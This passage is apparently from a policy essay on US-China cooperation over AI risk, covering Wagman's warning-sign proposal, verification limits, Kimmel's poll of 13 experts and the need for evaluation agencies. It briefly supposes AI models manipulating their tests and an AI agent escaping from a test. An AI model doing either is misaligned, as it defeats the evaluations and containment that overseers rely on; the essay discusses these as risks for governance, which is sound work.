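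Wagman (2026), who once led Israel's agency against money laundering, makes a more ambitious proposal in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. The two countries would agree on warning signs and on what developers must slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests. Since perfect verification is impossible, the aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its drawbacks large enough, that neither side would find it worthwhile.

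This would need far more verification than an incident hotline would. An outsider may be able to see a large new data centre, but can't see how much of a company's research is done by AI. Wagman's plan therefore depends on some of the research that Bucknall and colleagues recommend, and on companies letting inspectors see much more than data traffic.

Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial AI dialogues to rate 12 topics for feasibility and value. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more optimistic about almost everything. With only 13 people, all Kimmel's contacts or their referrals, the poll can't show what experts in general think, and it included no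 separate group of Chinese officials.

Chemical, biological and nuclear threats were among the topics that scored best on feasibility and value combined. They are also topics where sharing a detailed test would be most dangerous. Governments could start by exchanging warnings and agreeing on which AI abilities should trigger extra safeguards, while keeping their own test questions secret.

Even a modest exchange needs people who can use the information shared. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". If Beijing reported that an AI agent had escaped from a test, someone in Washington would have to work out whether American models could do the same. Safety researchers who had already compared methods with Chinese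 colleagues would be well placed to help.
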